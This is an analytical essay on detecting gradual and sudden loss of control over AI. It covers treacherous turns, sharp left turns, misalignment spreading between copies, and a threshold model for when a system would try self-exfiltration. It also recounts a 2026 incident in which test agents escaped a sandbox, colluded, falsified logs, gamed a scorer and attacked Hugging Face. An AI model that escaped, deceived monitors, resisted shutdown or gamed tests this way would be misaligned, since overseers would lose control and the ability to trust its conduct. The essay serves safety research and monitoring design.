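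In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote the policy. The company now publishes Risk Reports that cover all its deployed models, every three to six months according to thezvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, with updates on individual models in between. A report therefore still comes due even if no change to a model prompts one. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect in July, also lists capability thresholds that call for stronger protections, such as the ability to help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons. These thresholds are fixed, so they apply however slowly a model reaches them.

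The threshold for automated AI research includes a test of whether the speed of progress has doubled, or will double, compared with the fastest sustained rate that Anthropic observed without much help from AI. If progress sped up by 20% a year, it would reach double this fixed baseline in the fourth year, but a comparison with the previous year would never show a doubling.

Even with a fixed threshold, developers still need a way to measure whether a model has crossed it. In February 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the AI research threshold then in force, but wrote that ruling this out was becoming harder and more subjective than it would like. It had therefore promised a report on the risk of sabotage for every later frontier model that clearly exceeded Claude Opus 4.5. Because each new model is compared with that same model, a series of small improvements would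 eventually trigger a report.

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* covers incremental updates that bring "unexpectedly significant increases in capability", but it doesn't specify a baseline for the increase. Small gains would add up if OpenAI measured from the last assessed model, but might not if it measured from the previous update.

Most of these triggers respond to a model becoming more capable. A model that slowly stopped refusing harmful requests, while its abilities stayed the same, would set off none of the compute or capability thresholds. Periodic reports can cover such a change if somebody looks for it. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, assesses whether its models have developed bad tendencies, but one of its four arguments that severe hidden misalignment is very unlikely rests on experience with earlier Anthropic models. That experience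 is reasonable evidence about a model much like its predecessors, but it becomes weaker with each generation if confidence in the earlier models came from the same argument.

Anthropic has also changed what it commits to do after a trigger fires. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the first version of the policy committed Anthropic to pause development if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before the next level. The current version separates what Anthropic plans to do by itself from what it recommends for the whole industry, and Anthropic writes that it can't commit to following the recommendations unilaterally. It argues that if careful developers stop while others continue, those with the weakest protections will set the pace. A company could therefore detect every step of a gradual change and still decide to continue development.

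## The case that control would be lost by degrees

If a company detects a gradual change and carries on, others can criticise that decision. Several researchers think people could lose control without any such decision, through many reasonable steps that add up to an outcome nobody chose. Their concern goes beyond whether people can switch AI systems off. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) argues that humanity might keep control over the things it cares about without directly controlling AI systems. Conversely, people might be able to switch off any single system but have little say in where their society is going.

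*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* counts a loss of control as permanent only if people have lost meaningful influence over the direction of civilisation and have no realistic way of getting it back. People can have this influence without supervising every automated decision, and formal legal authority doesn't guarantee it. Anyone arguing that the loss would be permanent therefore has to explain both why people would let their influence go and why they couldn't recover it.

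### Success by the wrong measure

Christiano (2019), in *What failure looks like*, describes a slow catastrophe that he calls "going out with a whimper". His argument has four steps:

1. Trial and error works well for goals that people can measure quickly, such as persuading Bob to vote for Alice. It works badly for helping Bob decide whether he should, which requires an understanding of what would be good for him.
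2. Machine learning widens this gap because it can search an enormous number of strategies for the one that scores best.
3. Institutions already favour goals that are easy to measure, so systems that pursue such goals gain influence and human reasoning loses it.
4. The measures come apart from what people wanted. Police reduce complaints by suppressing them, for example, and investors own ever more on paper while their advisers trick them into thinking that their money is changing the world.

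A simple model shows why more searching makes a measure less trustworthy. Suppose each strategy's score is the sum of its real value, with a standard deviation of 1, and an independent misleading part, with a standard deviation of 3. On average, only a tenth of a high score is real. The best of 10 strategies scores about 4.9, of which 0.5 is real, and the best of 1,000 scores about 10.2, of which 1.0 is real. The gap between the score and the real value doubles, but the real value also rises. The model therefore explains why people would be misled, but not why their lives would get worse. Their lives would get worse only if the misleading part did harm itself, as fraud and manipulation do.

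In this scenario, AI systems gradually accumulate influence over decisions. No single step provokes much resistance, because people get richer for a while and the systems' conduct resembles ordinary corporate lobbying. Christiano expects well-informed people to disagree about whether things are going well, and thinks most of them may never agree that something has gone wrong.

Christiano accepts that slow change will at first leave people time to notice problems and correct them, by improving the measures and restricting the worst abuses. Later, he argues, the economy becomes too complex for unaided human reasoning to repair. Repairs then depend on automated trial and error, which again optimizes for something easy to measure, and millions of systems work against any large reform because it would lower their scores. In an interview with AXRP (2021), a podcast on AI safety, he compared the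 systems to 100 billion employees. By the time people wanted to dismiss them, there would be nobody else to do the work, and the employees could prevent their dismissal.

His reply also relies on competition. He writes that a state that slows down will rapidly fall behind economically and militarily. If slowing down cut a country's annual growth by two percentage points, its economy would be about a third smaller than its rivals' after 20 years. Few governments would slow down alone on those terms, but countries that slowed down together wouldn't fall behind one another. The essay describes how correction could fail but doesn't show that it would. It gives no evidence about when human repairs would stop working, and readers have complained that it is light on concrete detail.

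### Damage that outpaces repair

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) describes a scenario in which society visibly deteriorates, whereas in Christiano's it appears to prosper. The paper contrasts the usual "decisive" hypothesis, in which a superintelligent system causes an abrupt catastrophe, with an "accumulative" one. In the accumulative case, smaller disruptions gradually weaken society's resilience until a triggering event causes a sudden collapse from which it can't recover.

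Her illustration is set in 2040. AI-generated falsehoods have made rational public debate nearly impossible, household devices have become routes for cyberattacks, and governments watch their citizens constantly. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. Then a cyberattack blacks out parts of three continents. Markets crash, riots follow, and governments busy with their own crises can't organise a common response.

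Here, damage accumulates in the systems that would normally contain a crisis. Each harm is local and survivable, and Kasirzadeh argues that experts treat it as a social problem, separate from risks to humanity's survival, so nobody is responsible for the combined harm. Recovery becomes harder because damage to one part of society weakens the ability of other parts to correct themselves.

Whether accumulated damage leads to collapse depends heavily on how fast society repairs it. Suppose that AI does 10 units of damage a year, society repairs a fraction r of the existing damage each year, and collapse comes when damage reaches 100. The damage settles at 10/r, just as the gap between drifting data and a moving average settles at v/a. If society repairs half the damage each year, it settles at 20. If the repair rate falls to a tenth, the damage climbs towards 100, even though AI does no more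 harm each year than before. Supporting the accumulative hypothesis therefore requires a reason to expect repair to weaken, as well as a long list of harms.

One of the two objections Kasirzadeh answers is that past civilisations collapsed without ending humanity. She replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, as the rapid spread of COVID-19 and its economic effects showed. The pandemic is good evidence that a shock can spread everywhere, but weaker evidence for irreversible collapse, because the world recovered from much of the disruption.

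The other objection is that nobody could track so many interacting harms. She replies that recognising the complexity allows better monitoring, with measures of compounding effects and early warnings. Her proposal isn't yet a working trigger, because she leaves the choice of critical thresholds to later work and calls the identification of warning signals an open question.

### When institutions stop needing people

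People might also lose influence without any system failing. Kulveit and colleagues (2025) call this gradual disempowerment. They argue that governments and companies serve people partly because they need them as workers, taxpayers and customers. If AI does the work better and more cheaply, that need weakens.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, summarises what they expect in three areas. In the economy, AI replaces workers and then the people who make economic decisions. In culture, AI-generated content shapes what people believe and want, possibly by exploiting their weaknesses. In politics, an efficient state run by AI leaves citizens no real way to take part. These losses can reinforce one another, because a government that doesn't depend on its citizens' labour has less reason to listen to them, and citizens who get their news from its systems find it harder to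 organise.

Suppose the pharmacy chain has 40 pharmacists who can answer customers' questions, and four leave each year. The assistant can handle the extra questions, so the chain doesn't replace them. Nobody is dismissed, customers get faster answers, and a rival that kept hiring would have higher costs. After nine years only four are left, although nobody decided that the chain should do without pharmacists.

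This kind of competition can begin before machines completely replace people. According to *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use language models, workers will probably compete first with teams of people and AI assistants. If those teams are more efficient, their work could win even if the assistants have led it to conflict with human values. The study offers this as a possible link between individual use and gradual disempowerment, not as an effect measured across an economy.

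The change is hard to reverse because it takes away people's means of reversing it. Workers can't win much by striking against an employer who doesn't need them. On Jedlička's reading, Kulveit and colleagues also assume that security forces equipped with AI would prevent a revolution. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes the economic path as ending with people who have lost their jobs and can't afford what they need to survive.

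### Would people resist?

Institutions have adapted to slow change before, often because people forced them to. Jedlička argues that both Kasirzadeh and Kulveit and colleagues include feedback that makes the risks worse but none that limits them, so the societies they describe slide towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. He points to the Luddites, English textile workers who destroyed power looms in 1811 and 1812, to the farm workers who broke threshing machines in the 1830s, and to recent union action over AI in the creative industries. Many of the workers AI now threatens are highly skilled, which may help them organise.

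Jedlička also expects countries to diverge. The European Union's tradition of protecting workers may soften the shock of lost jobs, while China's government can restrict AI directly, so he thinks a single worldwide decline is unlikely. Fear of advanced AI might even cause what he calls a "social singularity", an upheaval that comes before the technology arrives and redirects or stops its development.

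Applied to the calculation above, his objection is that people would repair a larger share of the damage as it became visible. If they repaired 80% of it each year instead of half, the damage would settle at 12.5 instead of 20.

But the scenarios contain more resistance than this criticism suggests. In one of Kasirzadeh's examples, citizens resist surveillance and governments respond with more of it, and her chart of the gradual path shows temporary recoveries. Christiano, whose essay Jedlička doesn't analyse, expects popular campaigns for reform and some national attempts to slow down. So the disagreement is about whether resistance would work.

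History supports both sides. Jedlička acknowledges that the direct effects of machine-breaking were often short-lived. A strike can succeed while an employer still needs the strikers, so resistance has its best chance early, when the harm is still small and people disagree about it. He also concedes that a suppressed revolt could strengthen the existing order, and that societies which corrected themselves in the past might not manage it against AI more intelligent than humans. He identifies mechanisms without estimating their strength, so his paper gives good reasons to expect a less smooth path but doesn't show where it would end.

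### Would aligned systems prevent it?

These scenarios may need misaligned systems after all. Christiano presents his as a danger if researchers fail to solve intent alignment, the problem of building systems that try to do what their operators want. An investor with an honest adviser would learn that her money was achieving nothing. A government could ask its systems whether a proposed law would leave citizens powerless, and reject it if they answered yes.

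The argument for gradual disempowerment is supposed to survive this objection. An assistant that does exactly what the pharmacy chain wants still helps it operate without pharmacists. An honest warning also doesn't remove the pressure to compete. Suppose a system tells its owner that a more profitable successor has a 95% chance of being aligned. The owner might accept the 5% risk to keep up with rivals, but after 14 such upgrades, the chance that every successor was aligned is below one half.

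Still, if the systems remain aligned with their owners, the owners keep their influence. Power is then more likely to be concentrated in a few people than lost by humanity as a whole. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* leaves open how influence is distributed among people, so a single measure of human influence could fail to distinguish these outcomes. Rule by a few owners might be just as hard for everyone else to reverse. But the claim that all of humanity would lose control requires a further assumption, such as that the systems mislead their owners, or that competition is so strong that even the owners can't act on what they know.

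### What a trigger on one system can detect

The pharmacy's nine-year decline in staff shows why a trigger on the assistant would miss this kind of loss. Suppose the assistant's weights and notes never change and customers keep asking the same mix of questions. The distance from January's version is zero, the requests match the reference data, and the answers are as good as they were in the first test. Lowering the threshold would only bring more false alarms, because the trigger measures the assistant and not the chain's growing dependence on it.

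The chain can also still switch the assistant off, but doing so would now leave most customers without an answer. If customers ask 10,000 questions a week and each pharmacist can answer 250, the original 40 pharmacists could have answered all of them, while the remaining four can answer only a tenth.

The chain could measure this directly by switching the assistant off for one day each year and recording the share of questions that staff can answer. That share falls by ten points a year, so a trigger set to fire below 70% of the original capacity would fire in the fourth year. This design uses the familiar fixed reference and threshold, but the score measures the organisation instead of the software. Christiano's warning applies here too, because managers who are rewarded for passing the drill may hold it on a quiet day.

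Researchers have no agreed measure of human influence across a whole society. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) lists research that Kulveit and colleagues call for, including ways to tell when AI is helping people and when it is displacing their influence, and to find the points beyond which that influence is critically weakened. The paper warns that small reductions in human control might go unnoticed until people have given up authority, and suggests long-term studies or methods like time-series forecasting to infer the trend earlier. It says researchers also still need a formal definition of what to measure in military systems.

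It is also difficult to assign responsibility. The pharmacy's managers can run a drill, but no company or agency observes the whole economy. Kasirzadeh proposes a network of bodies that each monitor one sector and share their data, much as financial regulators watch for risks that spread between banks. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* likewise places much of the work after deployment, in managing how society adopts AI and making sure that people's basic needs are met, and a developer's release test happens too early to do either.

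### Aims that spread between copies

Other gradual paths involve changes in the systems themselves. One model's goals might change as it learns, or a harmful aim could pass from one running copy to another. Redwood Research's *Risk reports need to address deployment-time spread of misalignment* calls this spread between copies the most plausible near-term route to a model that consistently works against its developers. A model could start out mostly benign and pass its tests. Then one copy might adopt a harmful aim, for instance while working on an unusually ambitious task, and leave traces of it in shared code, memory files or public posts that other copies read. A more capable copy might deliberately alter other copies' instructions or tamper with the servers that run them.

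Testing before release can easily miss an aim that starts in very few copies. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that one copy in 100,000 adopts the aim. A developer who tests 20,000 conversations has about an 18% chance of seeing at least one case. If the number of affected copies then grows by 20% a day, their share passes 1% after 38 days. But if each affected copy passes the aim on to fewer than one other on average, the spread dies out. The rate of spread can therefore matter more than the rate at which the aim first appears.

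The weights never change in this example, but a monitor could detect the growth by regularly sampling the copies' behavior and comparing it with a fixed record from the time of release, as long as the sampled behavior revealed the aim. A well-chosen trigger might therefore catch this gradual change, unlike the pharmacy's growing dependence on an unchanged assistant.

The clearest real case is xAI's chatbot Grok, which for a period often called itself "MechaHitler" on the social network X. Redwood Research treats this as an odd trait that spread through the internet while the model was in use. The case shows that traits can spread this way, but not that copies would pursue a hidden long-term plan together. Redwood considers such a shared plan still quite unlikely because today's models are poor at long-term planning and at avoiding notice, but it expects the risk to grow as models improve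 and keep more memory between tasks.

Developers have paid little attention to the problem in their risk reports. Of the five reports that Redwood discusses, only Anthropic's on Claude Mythos explicitly covers misalignment that spreads during deployment. Meta's report on Muse Spark assesses loss of control overall but doesn't cover this route to it. OpenAI's report on GPT-5.5 contains relevant evidence, including on monitoring, but doesn't discuss misalignment spreading during deployment either. Redwood found no substantive analysis of loss of control in the reports on Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.1 and xAI's Grok 4.1. This is Redwood's reading of one report per company, and newer reports may have filled some of the gaps.

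Redwood largely agrees with Anthropic that Mythos isn't good enough at stealthy long-term planning to spread an aim without people noticing fairly quickly. But the report's overall risk assessments don't mention the threat again. Redwood also expects this lack of skill to stop being a barrier soon, and Anthropic would then need another argument. It could point out that earlier models showed no such spread in similar use, but that argument has the same weakness as testing each release only against the previous one.

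Redwood therefore wants developers to treat spread between copies as a separate path to harm, and to assess whether a model's motives stay stable throughout its deployment. It also suggests continual auditing, since a release-day test can't show which notes, instructions and messages the copies will have read a month later.

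## The case for sudden loss, and for slow build-up that ends suddenly

Regular audits can catch a harmful aim that takes weeks to spread, but they help less if a system behaves well until the day it causes harm. There are three well-known arguments that people could lose control of AI abruptly. They differ on whether anything measurable would change beforehand, and on whether an alarm at the moment of loss would leave time to act.

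### A system that waits for its chance

The philosopher Nick Bostrom described the "treacherous turn" in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). In this scenario, an AI system has a goal that its developers wouldn't accept. While the system is weak, it cooperates, because openly pursuing the goal would get it retrained or shut down. Once it is strong enough that nobody can stop it, it has no more reason to cooperate and pursues the goal openly. Good behaviour in tests is then poor evidence of good intentions, because a system that was waiting to gain strength would behave just as well.

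A clean test record is evidence against treachery only if a treacherous system would sometimes slip. If it would never slip, no number of clean tests would change the odds that the system is treacherous. If it would slip in one test in 1,000, then 3,000 clean tests would cut those odds by about 95%.

The system's skills and access would grow before the turn, and developers can measure both. Its plans might also show up in its written reasoning or its activations. But an alarm that responds only to bad conduct would go off after the system had decided it could win, so it would be in time only if the system had misjudged its chances.

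A common objection is that a system would probably try to deceive people while it was still bad at it, and they would catch it. But developers who catch a model deceiving them train it to stop, and this may remove only the deception they can see. Suppose a model would deceive its developers in 100 kinds of situation, and their monitors cover 90. Training could stop the deception in those 90 and leave it in the other ten, where the monitors would miss it. Still, developers who had found 90 would have good reason to suspect there were more, so the objection does weaken the claim that the turn would come without warning.

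### Skills that outrun restraint

A sharp left turn can happen without the system planning it. In *A central AI alignment problem* (2022), Soares guesses that some team will eventually build a system whose abilities generalise far beyond its training, enough to master fields such as physics, bioengineering and psychology. He expects that the properties that had made the system safe won't generalise along with its abilities.

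His main analogy is human evolution. Natural selection favoured those of our ancestors who left more descendants, and hunger and a sex drive evolved as a result. When humans became able to reason about reproduction, they didn't make it their overriding goal, but invented condoms and went on enjoying good food.

According to Soares, systems tend to converge on good thinking because many kinds of training teach the same lessons about how to think accurately. But good thinking can serve almost any goal, and nothing similar draws a system towards the goals that people want. Greater skill also makes restraints less likely to hold, since being shut down would interfere with almost any goal.

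He imagines a company that trains its systems to accept being shut down, to avoid strip-mining the landscape in the game Minecraft, and to answer moral questions correctly. This works, and the company concludes that alignment is easy. Then its system's abilities leap ahead, and the training to accept shutdown stops working even though the training in accurate thinking still works.

If Soares is right, a trigger based on alignment tests would not fire before the turn, because the scores would look good until then and might even improve. A trigger based on capabilities would do better, because a leap across many fields is a large change from any reference, fixed or moving. A developer that ran the capability tests during training, before giving the model access to anything important, could stop in time, but if it waited until the model was finished, its own staff might already be using it.

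Quintin Pope, an AI researcher, disputes the analogy with evolution. According to Byrnes's summary in *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, Pope argues that human abilities jumped because people could pass on far more of what they learned than other animals could. Language models already learn from what people have written, so he sees no reason to expect a similar jump from them.

Byrnes replies that passing on ideas is only part of how knowledge grows. People also pick out the ideas that make sense and build on them without any fixed limit. He thinks an AI system that did all of this could go far beyond existing human knowledge. When he wrote, he judged that public models couldn't do so to any significant degree, because what they worked out in use lasted only for a session. Continual learning could remove that restriction, so the technique that makes slow drift possible might also allow a fast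 rise in capability.

However, knowledge can grow smoothly even if it grows without limit. In Byrnes's example, mathematicians spend a month locked in a building with pens and paper and come out knowing more mathematics. They may well learn it a little each day, which would give an observer time to notice. The debate also relies heavily on a single case, human evolution, whose lessons for AI are disputed.

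Soares says that he could change his mind if he saw a technical understanding of intelligence, or if systems passed certain levels of ability without a sharp left turn. He doesn't specify the levels and expects to recognise them only when he sees them, which makes his prediction hard to test. He also concedes that most of the evidence he expects before such a turn is already available, so people who are sceptical now may stay sceptical until it is too late.

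### Failures that spread

Christiano's 2019 essay describes both the slow scenario of success by the wrong measure and a fast one that he calls "going out with a bang". In the fast one, training produces some systems that seek influence, because seeking influence is a good way to do well at many tasks. They behave well as long as that serves them. Meanwhile, society comes to depend on so much automation that it couldn't recover if many systems failed together.

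Then a war, a natural disaster or a cyberattack causes a few systems to fail. Their failure moves conditions further from the other systems' training data, so those systems fail too. The influence-seeking systems no longer gain by cooperating, because their influence now depends more on their position after the catastrophe.

A simple model shows how a slow change could set up such a cascade. Suppose each failure causes R further failures on average. If R is below 1, one initial failure leads to 1/(1 − R) failures in total, on average. If R is above 1, the cascade can keep growing until no systems are left to fail. Now suppose R rises by 0.05 a year as companies connect more systems to one another.

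| Year | R | Average failures per incident |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 2 |
| 5 | 0.75 | 4 |
| 8 | 0.90 | 10 |
| 9 | 0.95 | 20 |
| 10 | 1.00 | No limit |

The shift here is detectable because incidents double in size within five years, but somebody has to record incidents across many companies to see it, since no single system has to change. Christiano also points out that if people get good at stopping small failures early, they may never see the medium-sized ones that would have warned them.

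During the cascade itself, novelty triggers would fire almost everywhere, as their designers intended. But if the pharmacy's trigger sent half of its 10,000 weekly questions to the four remaining pharmacists, they could answer only 1,000 of those 5,000. Other companies would be short of people at the same time. So whether the alarm helped would depend on staffing decisions made years earlier.

Companies could lower R by using different models or by keeping equipment that works without AI. The essay does not estimate how closely failures would be linked, so it makes a cascade plausible without showing how likely it is.

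### When the chance of success crosses a line

In the cascade, R rises steadily but the outcome changes abruptly at 1. A single system's choices can follow the same pattern.

Suppose a system could gain something it values by a forbidden action, such as copying itself to an outside computer. Let p be its chance of success, B what it gains if it succeeds and C what it loses if it fails, both compared with continuing to cooperate. If it chooses whatever has the highest expected value, it will try when

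pB > (1 − p)C, or equivalently p > C/(B + C).

If B is 100 and C is 300, this threshold is 75%. Suppose p starts at 50% and rises by one percentage point a month, because the system gets slightly more skilled and its users give it slightly more access.

| Month | Chance of success | Expected gain from trying | Does it try? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | −100 | No |
| 20 | 70% | −20 | No |
| 24 | 74% | −4 | No |
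| 26 | 76% | +4 | Yes |
| 36 | 86% | +44 | Yes |

A step detector that compares this month's attempts with last month's detects no change for two years. It fires in month 26, when the attempt has about a three in four chance of succeeding. CUSUM does no better if it monitors attempts, because every monthly count before then is zero.

A slow-drift detector that monitors the system's skills and access has the opposite problem. If it fires whenever p rises five points above its reference, the first alarm comes in month 5, 21 months before the attempt. The staff investigate, find no misconduct and reset the reference to the current level. By month 25 they have had five alarms without finding anything wrong, so they may well ignore the next one.

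Setting the alarm for the right moment would require knowing the threshold, which depends on how heavily the system weighs success and failure. Neither weight is easy to measure. If C were 900 instead of 300, the threshold would be 90% and the system would wait until after month 40.

Differences between copies' thresholds would give some warning. If 1,000 copies had normally distributed thresholds with a mean of 75% and a standard deviation of 5 points, about one copy would be willing to try when p was 60%, and about 23 when it was 65%. Many of these attempts would fail and attract attention. But copies of the same model with the same task may have nearly identical thresholds. If they can communicate, one copy's discovery could also raise p for all of them at once.

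Developers could instead test whether a system takes a fake opportunity. If the system assigns a probability q to an opportunity being a test, its chance of success falls from p to (1 − q)p. With p at 90% and q at 20%, that is 72%, which is too low for it to try, so the test reveals nothing. But the same estimate would also keep it from trying real opportunities, as long as it couldn't tell them from tests.

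Another option is to keep p low by limiting access, which doesn't depend on an alarm. In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be*, Carlsmith likewise wants developers to control what AI systems can do as well as what those systems want. But limiting access costs money, because the access that makes a forbidden action possible often makes the system useful too.

The sudden part could also come first. A few copies of an AI might suddenly gain a hidden foothold in an AI company's computers, then become more powerful over months as the company handed more of its work to AI.

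### The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws. The models ran as agents, which use tools to work through long tasks, and OpenAI had turned off some of their usual safeguards. Some of the agents escaped their isolated environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Most of the agents involved used an internal research model trained to be highly persistent, and the rest used GPT-5.6 Sol.

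The technical report that OpenAI published in August gives these dates:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 20 April | Agents leave a file in a shared internal service that supplies software packages |
| 12 May | An agent leaves a message there asking for a missing file, and other agents soon leave requests too |
| 26 May | Agents reach the internet through this service, and around this time an internal team notices forbidden access and messages |
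| 27 June | A security tool raises an alarm, and staff trace it to the tests but decide not to stop them |
| 5 July | After the service breaks down, staff discover that agents had taken control of it |
| 7–8 July | The tests resume and agents set up a new message board |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into parts of Hugging Face's systems |
| 19 July | An alarm about OpenAI's own systems starts the investigation that uncovers the link a day later |

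The conduct therefore built up over 60 days, counting from the first message to the attack, or 82 days counting from the first file. Some of it also developed during training. OpenAI later reviewed its records and found that models had increasingly cheated and probed systems outside their tasks during training runs that contributed to the research model. Some of these actions earned rewards, which reinforced them.

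In one training run, the overall rate of unauthorised communication between agents stayed roughly constant, while more serious kinds, such as sharing data they weren't supposed to share, rose sharply. A trigger based on the overall rate would have missed this drift, as with the pharmacy's overdose questions. OpenAI counted the serious cases separately only after the attack.

The end came much faster. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, carried out its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) with a researcher from Redwood Research. The investigation found that about 1,200 agents used the main message board and about 700 joined the attack. On 11 July, participation among agents on the board rose rapidly from about 20% to over 90% after one agent confirmed a way to read files on Hugging Face's servers.

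This looks like the threshold example, in which a better chance of success changes behaviour all at once. But the agents also influenced one another. METR had AI agents classify the apparent motives of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. Of these, 97 hoped to learn how an automated scorer would judge their work, 25 had an assignment from another agent, and 21 wanted to help their peers. Individual thresholds and imitation could each produce a rapid rise, and we can't separate their effects using these counts.

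Some agents weighed risks much as the formula describes. One considered tampering with the scoring, estimated that this would help in less than 5% of cases and might carry a risk of over 20%, and dropped the idea. Others believed that the scorer would disqualify them anyway, so they were more willing to try experiments that could end their own runs. They had little left to lose, so C in the formula, and with it the threshold, was close to zero.

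The attack is a poor example of a treacherous turn, because the agents had been breaking rules for weeks and wrote openly about cheating in their reasoning. They tried to falsify records of their actions, apparently to fool the automated scorer rather than people. But their techniques also altered some of the records that METR's investigators read, so a system that wanted to deceive people might use similar methods.

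It isn't a clear case of a sharp left turn either, because neither report describes a sudden leap in the underlying model's abilities. But according to METR, the agents together reached milestones that even a long-running agent of similar ability probably couldn't have reached alone. A capability test on one isolated agent would therefore have underestimated p.

The same fault in the tests also pushed many copies in the same direction, which is a small-scale version of correlated failure. Of the 898 tasks, 198 (22%) had never been solved by any model, and some of those were probably impossible. The 198 unsolved tasks made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board.

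A slow build-up that ends suddenly fits best, but the alarms don't match the example's pessimistic version. They went off on 27 June and 5 July, 14 and 6 days before the attack. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several signs. OpenAI writes that some early signals could have led to a faster response. Its incident response leaders didn't yet understand how significant the messages between agents were.

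The repairs after 5 July also left part of the cause in place. OpenAI rebuilt the service, which erased the old message board, but agents had a new one within days. The research model had trained while agents were using the old board, so it had probably learned the habit, and rebuilding the service didn't change the model's weights.

The attack left little time to respond, because the agents went from running code on one Hugging Face machine to administrator-level access across several groups of machines in less than 13 hours. The alarm that led OpenAI to discover the attack came six days after the attack had ended. OpenAI has since installed monitoring that reads models' reasoning, and says it would have alerted the company's security team more than a day before the breach. That is plausible because the agents' reasoning was so explicit, but OpenAI is judging the monitor on a case it already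 knows.

People could still restrain the systems and shut them down, so neither this incident nor the earlier ones in May and June was a loss of control in the full sense. Hugging Face cut off the agents' access on 13 July. OpenAI stopped the tests on 20 July and all use and training of the research model on 25 July, although for several days it hadn't known that it needed to intervene.

The evidence for the slow part is also weaker than for the fast part. METR studied mainly the week of the attack, and OpenAI's terms for the investigation excluded how the behaviour arose in training, so the account of its origins comes only from OpenAI. METR relied heavily on AI agents, which it describes as often unreliable, to read about 1,300 very long records. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants future inquiries to establish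 whether misconduct emerged suddenly and whether particular training runs reinforced it.

### What would tell the paths apart

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 experts published in February, describes loss of control as AI systems operating outside anyone's control, with no clear way to regain it. That definition covers both sudden and gradual loss. The 2025 edition distinguished passive loss, in which people hand over decisions they can no longer oversee, from active loss, in which systems work to undermine control.

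The 2026 edition judged that systems at the time lacked the abilities needed for loss of control but were improving at relevant ones, such as working autonomously. It also reported that it had become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use. This makes a treacherous turn harder to rule out by testing, although a model that recognises a test may not be planning to behave differently outside it.

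Several kinds of observation would favour one path over another:

| Observation | Path it would favour |
|---|---|
| Serious misconduct grows steadily from version to version, in plain view of monitors | Loss by degrees |
| Organisations can do less without AI each year, though the systems themselves haven't changed | Loss by degrees |
| A model behaves well when it thinks people may be watching, and badly when it is sure they aren't | Treacherous turn |
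| One version leaps ahead in many unrelated fields and drops restraints that earlier versions kept | Sharp left turn |
| The failure of one AI system brings down more other systems each year | Correlated failure |
| Misconduct stays rare as access widens, then most copies act at about the same point | Slow build-up with a sudden end |

Developers could look for the last pattern now. They could give many copies of a model the same task in a sealed simulation, prevent them from communicating, and vary only the apparent chance that a forbidden action would succeed. If attempts rose gradually with that chance, early failures would probably give some warning in real use. If nearly all the copies began trying at the same point, developers could estimate the threshold and limit access to keep the apparent chance of success well below it. Either result would apply to real use only if the copies couldn't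 tell they were in a simulation.
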